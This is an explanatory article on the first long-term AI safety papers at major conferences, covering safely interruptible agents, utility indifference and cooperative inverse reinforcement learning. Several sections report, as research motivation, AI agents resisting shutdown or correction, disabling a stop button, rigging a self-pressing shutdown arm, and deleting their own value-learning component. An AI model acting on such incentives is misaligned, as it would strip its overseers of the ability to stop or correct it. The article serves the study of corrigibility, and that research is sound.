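# The first long-term AI safety papers in the main tracks of AI conferences, 2016–2017

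## Conference main tracks and long-term AI safety before 2016

In 2016 and 2017, a small number of papers about the long-term risks of advanced AI passed ordinary peer review at the large AI conferences, and four of them became well known. "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in June 2016. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, followed in December 2016 at Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, renamed NeurIPS in 2018). The same four researchers published "The Off-Switch Game" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in August 2017. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", by Paul Christiano and five co-authors, appeared at NIPS in December 2017.

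Long-term AI safety is research motivated by the harm that AI systems much more capable than existing ones might do. Grants for this kind of work began in 2015. In 2016 and 2017, Orseau and Armstrong asked how people could interrupt a learning robot without teaching it to avoid interruption. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors studied a robot that has to find out what a person wants, and then asked when such a robot would let the person switch it off. Christiano's group trained agents on people's choices between short video clips. Other safety papers reached main tracks in the same two years, and which came first depends on what counts as safety research.

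### Main tracks, workshops and blind review

In a conference's main track, full papers compete for places under ordinary peer review and then appear in the proceedings. Workshops are smaller side meetings, usually with lighter review, where people often present unfinished work. IJCAI's 2017 programme, *26th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 660 papers in the regular track, along with 39 workshops and 22 tutorials intended to offer "an informal setting" for new ideas.

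Safety researchers presented work in both main tracks and workshops. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out six papers relevant to long-term safety, two from the main conference and four from workshops. Saying that a paper "appeared at NIPS" therefore doesn't show how hard it was to get in. The *Proceedings of the Twenty-Sixth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also include more than the main track. Of their 781 papers, 660 are from the regular track, and the rest include papers from a separate track on AI and autonomy, summaries of journal articles and demonstrations. "The Off-Switch Game" is a main-track paper, listed under agent-based and multi-agent systems in *26th IJCAI 2017* (2017), the contents list in the computer science bibliography dblp.

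These conferences used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. In its 2016 *Call for Papers*, UAI told authors to remove names and affiliations, limited papers to nine pages plus one of references, and barred work already accepted at another refereed venue. It also warned that reviewers did not have to open supplementary material, where the longer proofs in theoretical papers tend to appear.

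In its *Reviewing Criteria*, UAI asked reviewers to comment on novelty, technical quality, potential impact and writing, and called novelty "arguably the single most important criterion". Reviewers who found concerns about long-term AI safety far-fetched could say so under potential impact, where one of the questions was whether the paper addressed an important problem. The technical quality questions covered sound results, well-supported claims and knowledge of prior work.

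The fullest account of the review procedure comes from NIPS (2016). One hundred area chairs oversaw the reviewing, with 20 to 30 submissions each. The plan was for each paper to have three invited reviewers and three volunteers from among the submitting authors, and papers received an average of 5.97 reviews. Authors then wrote a rebuttal, the reviewers discussed it, and pairs of area chairs made most of the decisions jointly. They did not rank papers by an overall score, because the organisers never computed one. About a third of the reviewers were PhD students, so acceptance did not necessarily reflect the judgement of the field's senior researchers.

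Blinding was also imperfect, because many authors put their papers online before the reviews were in. According to NIPS's *opening remarks* (2017), authors had posted 43% of that year's submissions online. The conference accepted 29% of the posted papers and 15% of the rest. Among posted papers, the rate was 35% for those that reviewers had seen online and 25% for those they had not. Reviewers may have favoured famous authors, or stronger groups may post more often and attract more readers. The organisers noted that many hypotheses fit the data.

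| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAI 2015 | 291 | 99 | 34% |
| UAI 2016 | – | 85 | – |
| NIPS 2016 | 2,406 | 568 | 24% |
| IJCAI 2017 | 2,540 | 660 | 26% |
| NIPS 2017 | 3,240 | 679 | 21% |

The figure of 85 papers for UAI 2016 is a count from the contents pages of the printed proceedings, AUAI's *32nd Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence 2016* (2016). The 2015 row, from UAI's *Submission Stats*, is included for comparison. Based on that row, an acceptance rate of about a third is a reasonable guess for 2016. Most accepted papers at NIPS were posters, and only 46 in 2016 and 40 in 2017 were given full talks.

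In computer science, a conference paper is usually the finished publication, whereas in most disciplines a conference talk previews a later journal article. Committees that hire, promote or award grants in computer science therefore look for papers at selective conferences. A doctoral student who chose a subject that appeared only in workshops and technical reports was taking a risk with her career, however good the work.

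### The long-term argument in 2015

The papers were motivated by the worry that a capable machine might be given the wrong objective. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer. The system might steal resources or kidnap human test subjects, because the goal its designers wrote down doesn't rule out these actions, even though they never wanted them. Understanding what the designers meant wouldn't make the system act on it, just as people use contraceptives despite knowing that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

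Soares cites an observation by Stuart Russell to explain why an omission can do so much damage. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often push the other variables to extreme values, because it will give up any amount of them for the slightest gain in the objective. If people care about one of those other variables, the solution that scores best may be dreadful for them. An early proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard, which he later acknowledged was flawed, would have had a machine maximise signs of human happiness in faces, voices and body language. Huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures would score higher on that measure than any number of contented people.

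Soares argues that patching the goal, for example by demanding real humans and then forbidding the system to drug them, closes only one route at a time, because the system goes on maximising the same quantity and takes the nearest route still open. He gives a real example of a search finding a route nobody had thought of. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit, and the resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio, amplifying signals from nearby machines.

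That case shows that optimisers exploit what their designers overlooked, but not that the result would be catastrophic at higher levels of ability. For that, Soares assumes that human values are complex and that getting even one dimension wrong could destroy most of what people care about, and he leaves the defence of this thesis to others. A reader who thinks a roughly right objective would lead to roughly good outcomes will reject that assumption.

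The other half of the argument concerns self-preservation. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running, even without a fear of death, because it can do little for the goal once it is switched off. Even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, he wrote, unless its builders took great care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which treats survival, resources and protection of one's present goals as means to very different ends.

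Soares applies the same reasoning to a machine that is supposed to learn its values from people. Suppose it currently gives high ratings to worlds full of happy-looking animatronics, and it predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer animatronics. If it can also remove the part of itself that does the learning, its current ratings favor doing so. Researchers named the opposite disposition, accepting correction or shutdown, corrigibility. Soares reports that, as of 2015, there was no complete proposal for building it into a machine.

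The argument holds for an agent that chooses the action it expects to score highest, models the world, including its own shutdown or correction, and can influence either. Nobody had a powerful system of this kind in 2015, so the argument was a prediction derived from premises, with few experiments to support it.

### Where the work had appeared

Most of this literature had stayed outside the main tracks. Omohundro presented his paper at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), part of a small annual series for people who wanted to build machines with broad, human-like ability. Bostrom wrote a book. *The Value Learning Problem* is a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and such reports do not need outside review.

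Workshops came closer to the mainstream. In January 2015, "Corrigibility", by Soares, Armstrong and two others, appeared in a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI, one of the field's large general conferences. The paper examined Armstrong's idea of "utility indifference", which adjusts an agent's utility so that it expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. The agent then has no incentive to prevent or provoke the press, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working.

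Reviewers at UAI or NIPS could check little in a prose argument about future superintelligence. The papers of 2016 and 2017 expressed parts of such arguments in the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

### The tools, on a grid of six cells

A robot stands on a small grid and wants to reach the goal.

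| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Puddle | Goal |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. Entering the goal earns 10 points and ends the episode. Entering the puddle loses 10 points, and every other move earns nothing. This is a **Markov decision process** (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (the moves), the probabilities of landing in each state after each action (here every move always works), a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

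Discounting multiplies a reward received t moves after the first move by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the dry route through A, B and C reaches the goal on the fourth move and is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 from the start. The wet route takes two moves and is worth −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1. A **policy** is a rule for choosing actions, and the **value** of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the robot can expect if it follows that policy from that state. Under the best policy, C has value 10, B has 9, A has 8.1 and the start has 7.29.

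The robot does not know these numbers at first. It can learn them by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, meaning the discounted reward to expect from taking a now and behaving in a certain way afterwards. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, **Q-learning** makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the maximum runs over all actions available in s′. **Sarsa** uses the action a′ that the robot actually takes next:

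Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Its name spells out the ingredients s, a, r, s′, a′.

Suppose the robot's estimates are already correct and α = 0.5. It moves right from A to B, then steps down into the puddle in one of its occasional random moves. At B, stepping down is worth −1 and going right is worth 9. Q-learning updates the estimate for the move from A using the higher value, so its target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which equals the old estimate, and nothing changes. Sarsa uses the value of the move the robot actually made, so its target is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and the estimate drops from 8.1 to 3.6. If the robot steps down at B one time in ten and makes no mistakes elsewhere, Sarsa's estimate for the move from A will settle, with a shrinking learning rate, around 0.9 × (0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1) = 7.2.

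Q-learning is **off-policy**, meaning it learns the value of the best policy while the robot follows another. In a finite MDP, it converges to the correct values if the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate. Sarsa is **on-policy**, meaning it learns the value of the policy the robot actually follows, including its mistakes. The distinction matters when a human can override the robot's actions.

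So far the designer has written the reward function by hand. If she includes the goal but forgets the puddle, the wet route has a value of 9 and the dry one 7.29, so the robot walks through the water. This six-cell example illustrates Russell's point about ignored variables.

**Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) works in reverse, inferring the reward from behaviour. Suppose an observer sees a person walk from the start to the goal by way of A, B and C. The detour suggests that the middle cell is unpleasant. If entering it carries a penalty of p points, the route through it is worth 9 − p, so a walker who chooses well takes the detour only when p is at least 1.71. This one walk fits a penalty of 2 as well as a penalty of 200. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes all routes equally good. IRL methods need extra assumptions to choose among such answers. The classical methods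 also assume that the demonstrations are optimal, which Krakovna contrasts with the instructive demonstrations of cooperative IRL.

Finally, the robot may not see everything that matters. In a **partially observable** MDP (POMDP), its observations are only evidence about the state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the middle cell is a puddle with probability q and dry otherwise. The short route is then worth 9 − 10q on average, and the robot should take it only if q is below 0.171. At q = 0.5 it goes round. If a moisture sensor that is right nine times in ten then reads "dry", q falls to 0.1, the short route is worth 8, and the robot takes it. The hidden fact could also be about a person, such as what she wants the robot to do.

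## June 2016: safely interruptible agents at UAI

An operator who keeps interrupting a learning robot may teach it to avoid interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong formally defined safe interruptibility, proved that this effect can depend on whether the robot runs Q-learning or Sarsa, and extended the result to an idealised agent that no computer could run. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind in London. Armstrong was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and was also affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Oxford's publication record, *Safely interruptible agents* (2016), gives the acceptance date as 6 May 2016, seven weeks before the conference opened in Jersey City. The paper contains definitions, theorems and two small examples, but no experiments.

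### The warehouse robot

A robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, which is higher because carrying matters more to the owner. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to quickly shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward for the trip. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6. The robot learns to stay inside and sort, although the owner still prefers carrying and nobody has changed the reward function.

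These figures count each trip as a single job, and the example works on that basis. In the paper's diagram, however, walking out is a separate step with no reward, so even a dry trip averages only 0.5 per step, and sorting would earn more even without rain. None of the theorems depend on the example.

The robot can learn this without knowing what a person or a button is. It only has to estimate that one choice brings less reward than another. A more capable learner might find an easier way to keep the reward for carrying, such as disabling the button, which is the outcome the paper is meant to prevent.

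Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data, an obvious remedy, can itself bias what the robot learns. The paper points to an example in an online note, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. Ignoring discounting, suppose action b is worth 1/2, while action a sometimes leads to a good branch worth 2/3 and sometimes to a bad one, for an average of 1/3. If the operator always interrupts in the bad branch and then deletes the episode, only the good branch remains in the data for a. Action a then appears to be worth 2/3, so the learner switches to it and is interrupted more often than before.

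### The debt to utility indifference

Armstrong had worked on a related problem for six years. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would plan to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's remedy was to make it indifferent between the explosion and its absence. Take all the possible worlds that share a history up to the moment of detonation, and let U₁ be the expected utility of those with an explosion and U₀ that of those without. Each world with an explosion, originally worth u, then gets the adjusted utility

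v = u − U₁ + U₀

If the AI expects 10 from surviving and 0 from destruction, the correction adds 10 to the value for destruction, so the AI gains nothing by guarding against the explosion. The programmers can do this even if u is far too complicated for them to understand.

Five years later, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applied the same kind of correction to an agent whose operators replace its utility function with another. At the switch, the agent receives the utility it would have expected under the old function minus the utility it expects under the new one, so it has no reason to block the change or hasten it. The UAI paper describes such "compensatory rewards" as a first attempt at the problem it addresses.

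Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved in *Corrigibility* (2015) that until an agent with this type of correction sees whether someone has pressed its shutdown button, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes nobody will. They also found a loophole. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from just watching the coin is 5. The agent can instead build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Under the correction, a shutdown is worth as much as the agent expects to get in the cases where the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of those cases, so building the arm raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10.

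The 2016 paper still aims for an agent that acts as if nobody would interrupt it, but changes how the agent learns instead of compensating it. MIRI said in its announcement of the paper that utility indifference concerns programmers who change an agent's goals, while interruptibility concerns programmers who override its policy. The coin trick fails under the new approach, because an agent that assumes it will carry on after tails still expects 0 from tails, with or without the arm. The agent still has no incentive to keep the button working, and Armstrong had already warned that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button for raw materials.

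### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts, written ⟨I, θ, π^INT⟩.

The **initiation function** I takes the history h of actions and observations and returns a number between 0 and 1 indicating whether the agent should be interrupted now. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, who adapted the idea to several learners at once in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), explain the function with a stop button, where I is 1 when the button is down and 0 when it is up. The function could also be an automatic detector that returns 1 when a robot comes close to a cliff.

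The **interruption policy** π^INT says what the agent does while interrupted, for example stop moving or step back from the edge.

The **bound** θ is a sequence of numbers θ₁, θ₂, … between 0 and 1 that limits how reliably the agent obeys. At step t, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ_t · I(h) and its own policy π otherwise. The operator INT turns any policy π into an interruptible one:

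INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

When the button is down and θ_t = 0.9, the agent takes its action from the interruption policy 90% of the time and from its own policy otherwise. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ is the chance that the agent complies once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it, and that θ and I are therefore both parts of the agent.

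Much of the paper depends on this choice. If the shutdown were part of the environment, going outside really would end in a shutdown half the time, and any good learner would find that out. Putting the override inside the agent leaves the environment unchanged. In the rain the robot performs the action "stop", which earns nothing, but the action "carry" still earns 1 whenever the robot takes it. In the data, it looks as if the robot had decided to stop, so an off-policy method can treat an interruption as one more departure from the policy it is learning about.

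The bound θ is needed because a learner has to explore. If the operator always interrupted in some state and the agent always complied, the agent would never try its own actions there and could not correct wrong estimates of their value. The definition also requires θ_t to approach 1 as t grows, because an agent that often ignores its stop button is of no use.

The probability that the agent obeys the button can't rise too fast. Suppose that on its nth visit to a state, the agent picks a random action with probability c/√n and ignores the button with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants no larger than 1. With m actions available, it then tries any given action on that visit with probability at least cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent is guaranteed to try every action infinitely often. If the chance of ignoring the button fell like 1/n instead,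 the corresponding sum would be finite and this guarantee would fail.

The paper also offers a schedule that depends only on time, θ_t = 1 − c′/log t, which rises slowly. With c′ = 1, an agent that has run for a million steps still ignores the command about 7% of the time while the button is down. The agent randomly decides whether to obey at each step, so an operator who holds the button down regains control quickly, but a single step may matter if the agent is at the edge of a cliff. The paper leaves open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

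### The definition of safe interruptibility

Informally, a learner is safely interruptible if, however often the operator has interrupted it, it comes to act as well as it could on the assumption that there will be no more interruptions. To make this exact, let V_t(ρ, π) be the value, from step t onwards, of following policy π without interruption after a history that policy ρ has produced. Let π* be the best uninterrupted policy for the environment. A base policy π is **strongly asymptotically optimal (SAO) safely interruptible** if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence θ_t rising to 1 such that, in every environment of the class considered,

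V_t(INT^θ(π), π*) − V_t(INT^θ(π), π) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

Both terms start from the interrupted learner's history. Their difference is how much better the best policy would do than the learner from that point on if the interruptions stopped. The shared history matters in environments that allow irreversible mistakes. If the robot has already fallen off the cliff, the definition compares it with the best policy for a robot at the bottom.

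The **weak** version (WAO) requires only that the average of these differences over the first t steps goes to zero as t grows. The agent can still lapse occasionally, as long as the share of steps with lapses also goes to zero.

The definition of safe interruptibility does not mention disabling buttons. "Safely Interruptible Agents" addresses that behavior indirectly, because a policy that is best for the task without interruptions gains nothing from preventing them.

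### Two states and two ways of being optimal

A policy that is optimal for the uninterrupted task meets the definition almost trivially. But an "int-optimal" policy, the paper's term for one that collects as much reward as possible *given* the interruptions, can fail even the weak version. The proof uses an environment with two states and γ = 0.5.

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | earns 1, leads to s₂ | earns 0.9, stays in s₁ |
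| s₂ | earns 1 | earns 0; an interruption forces this action |

Without interruptions, the best policy is to always take action a. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

If the operator can interrupt in s₂, with θ at least 0.5, the policy "always a" still earns 1 at the first step. At the second step, the agent is in s₂ and earns 1 only if it escapes the interruption, so that step contributes at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Even if every later step earned 1, these would add just 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The policy is therefore worth less than 1.75. Taking b in s₁ forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so the int-optimal agent does that and never enters s₂, where the operator could interrupt it.

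This agent loses 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at every step compared with the uninterrupted task, so the difference in the definition does not shrink to zero, even on average. Raising θ makes avoidance more attractive, because the limit of 1.75 falls towards 1.5 as θ approaches 1.

The example also shows that safety can reduce reward. While the operator keeps interrupting, the safe agent keeps walking into s₂ and earns less than an agent that avoids it. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use. The Future of Humanity Institute gave the example of a Mars rover training on Earth, where staff switch it off and return it to the start whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover can learn on the correct assumption that it won't be interrupted there. For a warehouse robot that will go on working in the rain, that assumption is false, and the owner accepts some lost reward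 in return for a robot that doesn't learn to avoid being stopped.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

The difficulty arises when people interrupt an agent that is still learning. If the agent could finish learning first, the operator could train it without interruptions and then apply INT to the result.

Suppose an agent in the two-state environment already has correct estimates for the uninterrupted task. In s₁, action a is worth 2 and b is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. In s₂, action a is worth 2 and b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent goes from s₁ to s₂, and the operator forces it to take b.

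Q-learning updates its estimate for the move from s₁ using the best value available in s₂, whatever the agent did there. The target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the estimate stays at 2 and the agent still prefers a. Interruptions can change how often the agent visits a state and tries an action, but they do not enter the target. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning converges to the same values as it would without interruptions, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is safely interruptible in the strong sense.

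Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took, which was the forced one, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.3, the estimate for the move falls from 2 to 1.85. This is below the 1.9 for b, so after a single interruption the agent prefers to stay in s₁. Sarsa treats interruptions like the accidental steps into the puddle, so it learns the value of the interrupted policy. The paper uses the two-state environment again to show that Sarsa fails even the weak test.

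A one-line change to Sarsa fixes this. In Sarsa's update, a′ is the action the agent takes next, forced or not. **Safe Sarsa** keeps the formula but draws a′ from the agent's own policy in s′, so a′ is the action the agent would have chosen without an interruption. In the example, a′ would be a, apart from the occasional random choice, so the target returns to 2. Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense, provided that the agent keeps exploring while its rate of random choices gradually falls toward zero.

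Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, showed that the repair is the old compensation in another form. For Sarsa, the compensating term is

αγ [ Q(s′, action the agent would have taken) − Q(s′, action it took) ]

In the two-state case this comes to 0.3 × 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.15, which brings 1.85 back up to 2. For Q-learning the term is always zero, so the algorithm needs no change.

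These theorems hold for environments with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Such environments exclude permanent damage, although the paper lists preventing "irreversible consequences" among the uses of an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong concede that their assumptions about the environment are strong, and then consider a much wider class of environments.

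### An agent for every deterministic computable environment

The natural candidate for an ideal learner was AIXI, an uncomputable theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and plans ahead optimally. But it explores too little to be even weakly asymptotically optimal, so Orseau and Armstrong used an agent from Tor Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011).

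That agent works through a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step, it takes the first environment on the list that fits everything it has seen and follows the best policy for that environment. At step t, it also has a probability of 1/t of starting a burst of log t random actions. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent of this kind is weakly asymptotically optimal and that no computable agent can be. They also proved that no agent, computable or not, can be strongly asymptotically optimal under any reasonable form of discounting.

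For interruptions to be safe at the original rate of exploration, θ_t would have to follow 1 − 1/log(log t), which is only about 0.62 after a million steps. "Safely Interruptible Agents" therefore raises the chance of starting a burst of exploration to roughly 1/√t, which allows θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), or about 0.93 after a million steps. It also keeps the agent's policy fixed between bursts to simplify the proof.

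The proof that this agent is weakly safely interruptible has two parts. First, the agent moves down its list only when the evidence rules out an environment, and it can never move past the true one, so it eventually settles on some entry. Suppose the policy for that entry kept doing noticeably worse than the best policy. Then some short sequence of actions would produce an observation inconsistent with that entry. Each random burst has a small probability of containing that sequence without interruptions, and those probabilities add up to infinity over time. The agent would therefore eventually perform the sequence and discard the entry, which contradicts its having settled. Second, the bursts take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. The first million steps contain about a thousand bursts, none longer than 14 steps, so they fill at most about 1.4% of that time.

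Orseau and Armstrong present this theorem as a counterexample to the concern, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The theorem refutes the claim that any agent good enough at learning must resist. Omohundro had made an exception for builders who took great care, and the theorem is an example of such care. The agent can learn to predict when people will press the button, but it always plans as if its chosen actions will be carried out. An agent that included the override in its plans would avoid s₂, as the int-optimal policy does. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, pointed out that the result does not cover an agent that foresees interruption and needs to keep running to reach its goals.

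### Limits stated in the paper

The paper assumes that the operator has written a correct reward function, and examines only whether interruptions interfere with learning. It therefore leaves out the problem of wrongly specified objectives, which motivated much of the earlier literature. Interruption is still useful under this assumption, because an agent that is still learning makes mistakes even with the right reward. But if the reward function is wrong, a safely interruptible agent still learns to maximise it, and resumes doing so after each interruption.

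"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether every learning algorithm can be made safely interruptible as easily as Sarsa. Its example is policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions from a table of estimated values. The repair to Sarsa changes one entry in the update of such a table, so it has no obvious counterpart in policy search.

Orseau and Armstrong also left scheduled interruptions unsolved. If an operator switches a robot off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should not resist, but it should put down whatever it is carrying beforehand. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again, so it would keep working until the shutdown. They thought this case might need "a completely different solution".

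## December 2016: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning at NIPS

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the operator had written a correct reward function. Six months later, at NIPS in Barcelona, four researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They described a robot that works for a person when only the person knows what she wants. They defined this situation as a game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), proved three theorems about it and ran a simulation on a grid.

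### Two faults in plain inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning seems to offer a simple way to give a robot the right objective. The robot infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, then maximises it.

One fault is that the robot would adopt her reward function as its own. Her morning behavior shows that she wants coffee, so the robot would want coffee too. Hadfield-Menell added in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that such a robot would wash its own face. The designer can easily correct this by setting the robot's objective as getting reward for the person and having the robot use IRL only to find out what that reward is. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell gives a lay version in which the robot discovers that coffee matters to her and makes it for her without being asked.

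The other fault is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as she can, as if nobody were watching, but that is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A person who knows that the robot is learning might explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and tell it what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask what a button does, or make a bad first cup under her guidance. Plain IRL allows none of this, because the robot only watches the person do the task. The robot can also misread a lesson. If she walks to a cupboard just to show it what is inside, a robot that expects efficiency will conclude that she likes going to the cupboard.

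### The game

A CIRL game is a Markov decision process with a second actor and a hidden reward parameter:

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world |
| A^H, A^R | the actions open to the human H and the robot R |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions |
| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ, which only the human observes |
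| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | the reward, which is the same for both players |
| P₀ | the joint probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know |
| γ | the discount factor |

Before play begins, the starting state and θ are drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. In each round, both players observe the current state and choose an action. They then see each other's action and both receive the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and T determines the next state.

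Under the definition, the robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards. The robot therefore tries to maximise a reward that it never sees, and has to work out from the human's behaviour what is rewarded.

The human teaches and the robot learns because they share a reward, not because the definition requires it. The human may accept a worse result now if a better-informed robot will serve her better later, and the robot benefits from learning θ.

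A 2014 model by Alan Fern and colleagues also had an assistant that did not know a person's goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment, so she could not choose to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled the person as a player who could make that choice.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also compared its game with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has desires of his own. In CIRL, the robot and the human disagree only because the robot lacks information. This follows from the game's definition, which assumes that designers can build a machine whose only aim is to maximize the human's reward but does not specify how.

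CIRL later became the simplest case of a wider class called **assistance games**. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the person's goal, but the machine has to learn it by interacting with her. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists several extensions of the basic game, including versions with people who act irrationally, people who do not yet know their own preferences, and groups of people.

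Much depends in these games on the robot's prior, its starting beliefs about what the person wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying a prior over reward functions. Evidence can often correct a rough prior, but if the prior gives zero probability to what the person wants, Bayes' rule will keep it at zero whatever she does. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that many failures come from features missing from the set of possible rewards. His example was Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. This is the same problem of ignored variables that Russell described, except that the variables are missing from the prior instead of the reward function.

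### Reducing two players to one planner

Planning for two players with private information is usually very hard, because each has to consider what the other may have seen and what the other believes about them. The general problem, a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

CIRL games are easier because both players see every state and action. The only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore use a 2013 method by Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues that replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator.

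The coordinator sees what both players see, but not θ. In each round it gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The human takes the action that the rule prescribes for her θ. The coordinator observes this action, works out from the rule which values of θ would have led to it, and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule.

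This is an ordinary POMDP with a single decision-maker. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the POMDP's hidden state has only |S| × |Θ| possible values and that the coordinator can match the reward of any pair of policies in the original game. With 100 world states and five possible rewards, there are 500 hidden states, however long the game lasts. In a general decentralised problem, the hidden state would also include everything each player has observed so far, which grows with every round. Avoiding this growth produces the exponential saving that the paper reports.

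The theorem also implies that the robot can act optimally without remembering the full history. Any POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current belief. The coordinator is uncertain only about θ, and it has the same evidence as the robot. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot acts on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human acts on both of these and θ itself.

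The drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator has to choose among a huge number of rules. With |A^H| human actions and |Θ| possible rewards, there are |A^H|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator can combine each with any robot action. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives the example of a kitchen in which each player can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing. With two recipes, there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations per round, and with six there are 16,384.

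*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made this computation unnecessary. Because the human knows θ, an algorithm can calculate her best action directly for each plan the robot might follow and ignore the other rules. In the dissertation's example of a small kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory. Larger problems remain difficult, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe this kind of planning as too slow for a robot to do while helping someone.

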